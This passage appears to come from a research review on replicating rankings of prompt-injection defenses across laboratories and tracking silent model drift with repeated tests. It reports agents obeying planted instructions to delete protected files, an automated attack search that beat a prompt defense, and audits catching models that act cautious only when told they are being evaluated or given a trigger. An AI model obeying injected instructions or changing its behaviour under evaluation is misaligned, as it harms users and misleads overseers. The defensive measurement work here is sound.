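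At least two of the models should be open-weight models that every laboratory runs from the same files with the same settings. If the laboratories' rankings on one of these models differ by more than chance allows, the cause must be differences in their setups. The study should also include commercial models because companies use them, but providers may change them while the study is running.

All laboratories should use the same list of fixed attacks. For adaptive attacks, they should share the attacker's code, underlying model and budget, and each should repeat the search several times. Defenses that require training should also be trained more than once. Dhouib and colleagues trained each of their defenses from three random starting points, which shows how much results vary between training runs within one team.

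The laboratories also need to fix a plan before seeing any results. *Many labs 2* (2018), which repeated 28 findings in 125 samples, had its protocols reviewed in advance. For defenses, the plan should define a successful attack and specify how to handle unfinished runs and rejected messages. It should also set a minimum for benign utility and the smallest gap that counts as a difference in rank. Without these rules, each laboratory could make reasonable choices that favor a different defense.

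Finally, the laboratories should publish a log of every trial. The pilot exercise shows how logs can resolve a disagreement, while one reported reversal of prompt defenses is harder to check because its log was lost. *Semantic Overlays* (2026), which introduces a trained defense against prompt injection, comes close to providing what other laboratories would need. It includes code, training data, trained models and a list of every departure from the benchmarks' published software. The training takes about 32 hours on one graphics processor, so another laboratory could repeat it without much computing.

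If all laboratories run the same code, they will probably agree, but their results may not hold when a company builds the defense itself. For this reason, McShane and colleagues recommend varying the methods systematically. The study could have two rounds, one with shared code and one in which each laboratory builds the defenses from written descriptions. Any extra disagreement in the second round would show how much a ranking depends on the implementation.

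Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to replication. An AgentDojo run costs about $35 on GPT-4o. At that price, three laboratories could each test six defenses and an undefended agent on ten models for about $7,350 in total per round, excluding repeats, adaptive attacks and any extra model calls.

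## Repeated measurement as providers change their models

A replication across laboratories can take months, and commercial models may change in that time. A company that keeps the same defense and model has a similar problem, because the provider may have updated the model without changing its name, and a different defense may now work best.

### Four changes that people call drift

Any difference between an old result and a new one can look like drift. At least four changes can cause such a difference, and each needs a separate check.

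The easiest change to notice is a new named version, as when Anthropic followed Claude Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 4.5. For ranking defenses, the new version counts as another model. In the task-tampering comparison, the full version of DRIFT ranked third of nine defenses on Sonnet 4 and seventh on Sonnet 4.5. Testers can avoid mixing versions by requesting a dated model name and recording it. Undated names are riskier because a provider can point them at a newer version. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a study that tested ChatGPT-5 under an undated name twice, two months apart. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed.

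A provider can also change a model without announcing it or changing the name, for example by altering the weights, the default settings or a filter in front of the model. If new training makes the model better at ignoring planted instructions, a prompt defense could drop below an enforced rule in the ranking. A new filter could make every defense look perfect. In one scenario in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, the platform's content filter stopped 238 of 250 responses from Claude Opus 5, so the zero ASR is weak evidence about the model. To look for unannounced changes, testers can rerun the same cases with the same script and compare any difference in results with the usual variation between reruns.

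Requests under one name may also go to different servers, which can run different software or different copies of the model. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites a 2025 Anthropic report on routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If two defenses' runs mostly reach different servers, their ranking may reflect the servers. OpenAI labels responses with a fingerprint, a code for the server configuration, so testers can compare results that share a fingerprint. Google and Anthropic provide no equivalent, so testers of their models can only mix the runs of all defenses in random order.

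Finally, the testers may have changed their own prompts, scripts or scoring. In one set of tests, GPT-5.1 had an ASR of 77% in early August 2026 and 0% in mid-August. The 0% counts only deletions that name the protected folder, and including deletions that name its parent folders raises it to 30%. Running the old and new scripts on the same day would show how much of a difference comes from the scripts.

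### Why defenses need testing at the same time

The earlier equation for attack success can include the time of the test, t:

log-odds of p(d, m, t) = M(m, t) + D(d) + I(d, m, t).

If defenses A and B run at the same time, M(m, t) cancels, so only a change in the interaction I can reorder them. If A ran in May and B in June, A's apparent lead also includes M(m, May) − M(m, June), which depends on neither defense.

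Suppose the undefended ASR is 40% in May and 20% in June. Defense A, tested in May, halves the ASR to 20%. Defense B, tested in June, stops only 30% of the attacks that would have succeeded, but its ASR is 14%. B looks better, although A is stronger in both months. Anyone who combines results from papers published months apart can make this mistake, even if every paper used the same model name.

### Comparisons between servers and dates

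*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* includes many repeated measurements of its file-deleting agents. Some of these measurements isolate a single cause much better than others.

| Comparison | ASR | What else differed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 on two server fingerprints | 0.8% and 21.6% | Nothing known |
| GPT-4.1-mini, three sessions on August 14 | 98.7%, 97.3% and 98.9% | Nothing known |
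| GPT-5.2, two runs on one day in August | 1.3% and 9.3% | Possibly the server |
| GPT-5.4, July and August | 100% and 0% | Script and wording |
| GPT-4.1-mini, June and August | 78.7% and 0% | The whole experiment |

The GPT-4.1 comparison is the best evidence that the server matters. With the same system prompt and attack, the agent called the deletion tool in 1 of 126 trials on one fingerprint and 16 of 74 on the other. If the trials were independent, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a million times.

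A gap this large could easily create a false ranking. Suppose defenses A and B both do nothing, but 90% of A's runs reach the first server and 90% of B's reach the second. A would then have an ASR of about 3% and B about 20%.

Other differences between fingerprints are much weaker evidence. GPT-4.1-nano had ASRs of 33.4%, 36.7% and 80.5% on three fingerprints, but none of its 11 test conditions ran on more than one of them, so the gap may come entirely from the conditions.

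Results were mostly similar when runs were repeated on the same day. Besides the August sessions in the table, GPT-4.1-mini ran in five consecutive sessions on July 22 and deleted files in all 50 attacks each time. GPT-5.2 was an exception, with 2 successful attacks out of 150 in one run and 14 in another on the same day. The paper attributes this gap to differences between servers.

The paper also reports a large experiment run on two consecutive days in October, the second time with all trials in random order. Only one of the 80 combinations of model, prompts and message format had a significantly different ASR on the second day. About four would differ by chance if all the ASRs were well above zero, but many were at or near zero.

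The comparisons between months don't isolate the effect of time. GPT-5.4's attack success rate (ASR) fell from 100% to 0% in August, possibly because the provider changed something, but the tester had also changed the script and wording. In a separate test, GPT-5.4's ASR was 100% with three wordings of the attack and 17.3% with a fourth, so wording alone can produce a large drop. In October, GPT-5.4 deleted files in all 149 trials under another script. The August result is therefore poor evidence that the provider had fixed the weakness.

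One rerun comes closer to isolating the effect of time because in October the author reused a script from July with the same prompts, message format and output limits. The script includes an instruction to check for forged authority before acting, which is in effect a prompt defense. Despite this instruction, GPT-4.1-mini deleted files in 149 of 150 trials in July and 150 of 150 in October.

The instruction's effect on GPT-5.4 seems to have changed. The paper reports a 16.8% reduction in July. In October, GPT-5.4 deleted files in every valid trial without the instruction and in none of 150 with it. If that difference is real, the instruction went from weak to highly effective on GPT-5.4 while remaining useless on another model.

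The paper doesn't attribute the change to the provider. The author reached commercial models through an institutional gateway, which forwards requests, and could not verify which model answered. The July records are also incomplete, and 95 of that month's 150 trials with GPT-5.5 ended in errors.

### An effect that disappeared within a month

Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, reports what looks like a clear silent update. GPT-4o judged answers that another model wrote using one of 11 prompting strategies. In each round, the software drew one of the strategies at random according to their current weights. GPT-4o compared the resulting answer with a standard one, and the software then raised or lowered that strategy's weight. Liu measured how much earlier training on text tasks changed the final weights on visual tasks,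 with a score of 0 meaning no difference.

In May 2026, the score averaged 1.18 over eight runs and ranged from 0.74 to 1.74. In June, it was zero in all eight runs. Both batches used the same procedure and the same dated model name, gpt-4o-2024-08-06. Liu calls a silent model update the only plausible explanation.

The rest of the study makes that inference doubtful. Both batches reached GPT-4o through a proxy, an outside service that forwards requests. On June 27, Liu repeated the test through a different service, using the same dated model name, and got a score of 0.99. Ten more runs that day, five with each of two weight-update rules, all showed the effect. An update by OpenAI could explain the zeros only if OpenAI later reversed it or did not apply it to every route to the model.

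The zeros are also suspiciously exact. The software chose strategies at random, so the weights should have differed slightly even if the judge had no preference. They would be identical if the software never updated them, perhaps because the judge's replies were missing or unreadable. In a separate check, GPT-4o's results showed no preference among strategies and an accuracy of zero, and Liu excluded them as a data artifact.

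A fault in the proxy or the June runs is therefore at least as plausible as a silent update. The paper's statistical test shows that the two batches differ, but not why. The case still matters for defenses because many use a hosted model as a guard, and many tests use one as a judge. A fault in either could change a ranking even if the agent's own model stays the same.

### Change between named versions

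*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known early study of changing model behavior, found that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% in March 2023 to 10% in June. Chishti and colleagues describe this as a fall without any version change, while Kaplan describes the study as a comparison of versions. The disagreement shows how easily readers confuse a new version with an unannounced change to an existing one.

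Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, compared four named chat model releases with a later named release from each of the same companies. They gave every model the same 726 harmful prompts, half of them with images, and people rated the responses. The table uses the ASRs from the paper's appendix because some figures in the main text differ from them.

| Company | Earlier model | ASR | Later model | ASR |
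|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 9% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 19% | GPT-5 | 27% |
| Alibaba | Qwen VL Plus | 39% | Qwen Omni | 34% |
| Mistral | Pixtral 12B | 62% | Pixtral Large | 55% |

The four companies rank in the same order in both generations, and also when prompts with and without images are counted separately. The gap between the safest and the most vulnerable company shrank from 53 points to 36. With only four companies, a random order would have a 1 in 24 chance of matching the earlier one, so the match is modest evidence of stability.

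The changes in ASR are harder to interpret, because 17 people rated the first generation and 12 rated the second. A less accurate panel would produce much the same pattern, since rating errors raise low rates and lower high ones. But some of the change is probably real. The newer GPT and Claude models refused outright less often than their predecessors, which would give them more chances to produce something harmful.

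Ford and colleagues' results suggest that a company's models can keep their relative safety from one release to the next. However, they tested no defenses, and a defense may still gain or lose effectiveness on the new version.

### Three audits of a model's responses

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used item response models to build three tests for changed behavior. They tried the first two on chat models instructed through a system prompt to act with maximum caution because they were being evaluated. Some models were cautious on every HarmBench request, some only in their weakest category of harm, and some only when a trigger phrase appeared.

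The person-fit test looks for an unlikely pattern of responses. It works as follows:

1. Estimate the model's strength from its responses.
2. Use that strength to calculate how likely the model was to pass each item.
3. Add up the logarithms of the probabilities of its actual responses.
4. Subtract the total expected for that strength and divide by the standard deviation.
5. Flag the model if the result is below −0.87.

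For example, a model may have a 95% chance of passing an easy item and a 20% chance of passing a hard one. It then has a 76% chance of passing only the easy item and a 1% chance of passing only the hard one. Both results score one out of two, but the second is suspicious.

The ability-shift test runs the model on 40 items and compares its estimated strength with an earlier estimate. It flags a difference larger than the uncertainty normally expected with 40 items. The table shows how often the tests detected the altered models, with about 30 runs in each row.

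| Where the model was cautious | Person-fit | Either test |
|---|---|---|
| Every request | 35% | 94–97% |
| Weakest category only | 90% | 94–97% |
| After a trigger phrase | 97% | 94–97% |

The ability-shift test alone caught 84% of the models that were cautious everywhere. The researchers set the person-fit test's threshold to give a 10% false-alarm rate on 171 ordinary models. Using both tests can only raise that rate.

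The third test, response fingerprinting, compares responses item by item with a stored set from the same model, because two models can have the same score but pass different items. (These fingerprints are unrelated to OpenAI's server codes.) Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected new responses from 16 endpoints, the addresses through which providers serve models, on 500 items each. The test correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. It could not tell apart two other catalog entries, which probably led to the same model.

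Fingerprinting needs a baseline because endpoints don't repeat their responses exactly. In repeated collections, the typical endpoint's responses differed on 2.8% of items under one scoring method and 25% under another. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, one endpoint's responses differed from those of two months earlier on 33.6% of items, compared with an expected 2.0%. Something probably changed, but the evidence is weaker than it appears because TruthfulQA used the less stable scoring method.

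A company could use fingerprinting as an inexpensive warning that its model has changed, but it would still have to rerun the defenses to find out whether their ranking had changed too.

### How small a change a test can detect

Failing to find drift means little unless the test could have detected it. Kaplan, who worked with two small open models (Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B), treats this problem like calibrating a laboratory scale.

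Kaplan first ran a null test, in which each version of a model answered every question twice. The true difference between the two sets of answers is zero, so any measured difference is noise. The main question set had 30 questions about whether a model seeks resources or influence it doesn't need, each in six wordings. Two other sets covered accepting human oversight and refusing harmful requests. Across 40 model versions and settings, there were 2 false positives on the main set, 1 on the oversight set and 0 on the refusal set, compared with an expected 2 on each.

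Kaplan next created drift of known strength by fine-tuning the models on 6,000 medical answers and varying the share that was subtly harmful from 0% to 100%. He used a fine-tune on correct answers as the comparison, to separate the effect of harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

The smallest drift the test can detect 80% of the time, at the 5% significance level, is 2.8 times the standard error. For the main set of questions, this ranged from about 3 to 11 percentage points. Detecting a drift half as large takes four times as many questions. The model that scored the answers contributed only 2% to 16% of the noise, so improving the scorer would help much less than adding questions.

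With reasoning on, Qwen showed no detectable drift until 90% of the training answers were harmful. With reasoning off, the version trained on 75% harmful answers gave the safe answer 30 points less often than the comparison model. A provider that shortens a model's default reasoning could therefore alter its behavior without changing the weights. Tests of defenses should record the reasoning setting and keep it fixed.

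The drift in Kaplan's study came from deliberate fine-tuning, so the study shows what the method can detect rather than how often providers change their models. In the same study, an unmodified model's results could vary by up to about 3 points between server instances, so even a model whose files never change is not a perfectly fixed reference.

The same calculation applies to rankings. A tester needs four ASRs, one for each defense in each session, to see whether defense A's lead over B has changed since an earlier session. If each ASR is near 10% and comes from 500 independent attacks, the smallest detectable change in the lead is about 7.5 percentage points. Many published leads are smaller than that. Using the same attacks in both sessions should make smaller changes detectable, because differences in attack difficulty partly cancel out.

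### Re-testing a set of defenses

These studies all track models, but none re-tests a set of defenses over time. The closest evidence is the July and October runs of one instruction and an attack from *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*. In that paper, an automated search found a text that beat GPT-4.1-mini's best prompt defense on all 120 new tasks, but the text no longer worked in later tests. By then, the undefended model also resisted in some tests, so the attack's later failure can't be credited to the defense.

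A company or laboratory could track a ranking with the following scheme:

1. Save the attacks, ordinary tasks, scripts, scoring rules and model settings, and record the dated model name and any server fingerprint.
2. For each attack, run the undefended agent and every defense close together in random order. A change in the model or server during the session then affects all of them about equally.
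3. Include an anchor, meaning an open-weight model that runs from the same saved files and software each time. Its undefended ASR should be well above 0% and below 100%, so that a change in either direction can show.
4. Repeat the whole session within a day or two to measure how much the results vary when nothing is known to have changed.
5. Run it again after a new model version, a new fingerprint, or a change to the settings, prompts or scripts. Because silent changes give no notice, also run it on a schedule. Liu recommends a new baseline every month.

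The anchor and the undefended agent help to locate the cause of a change.

| Result, compared with the previous session | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The anchor's results change | The tester's own setup changed |
| The anchor is steady, but the undefended ASR changes | The commercial model or its servers changed |
| The anchor is steady, but the gap between two defenses changes | At least one defense now works differently on the commercial model |

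These readings apply only to changes larger than those in step 4. They can also miss faults that affect only the commercial model. In one experiment in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, all 500 trials with GPT-5.5 failed because the provider rejected the requested temperature setting, and the script recorded them as resisted attacks. Testers should therefore count errors separately from resisted attacks.

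Saved attacks are good for detecting change but give an increasingly poor estimate of risk, because providers may train new models to resist them. For the leading defenses, each full re-test should include a new adaptive search with the same attacker and budget. Defenses that use a hosted guard also need re-testing when the guard changes, even if the agent's model doesn't.

Chishti and colleagues propose setting pass marks for each type of risk in advance and holding back any update that misses one. This works when a company can stay on the old version. If the provider changes the model without notice, the company has no update to hold back and would need a fallback, such as a second defense or tighter limits on the agent's tools.

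Pass marks are also unreliable without enough test cases. Suppose a defense has a true ASR of 4% and fails if the measured rate is 5% or more. With 100 attacks, it would fail about 37% of the time by chance. With 1,000, it would fail about 7% of the time. A company that changed defenses after every failure on the smaller test would often replace one that actually met the standard.

An AgentDojo run costs about $35 on GPT-4o, so one session with the undefended agent and three leading defenses would cost about $140, not counting the anchor and adaptive attacks. Most companies could afford to repeat the session every month.
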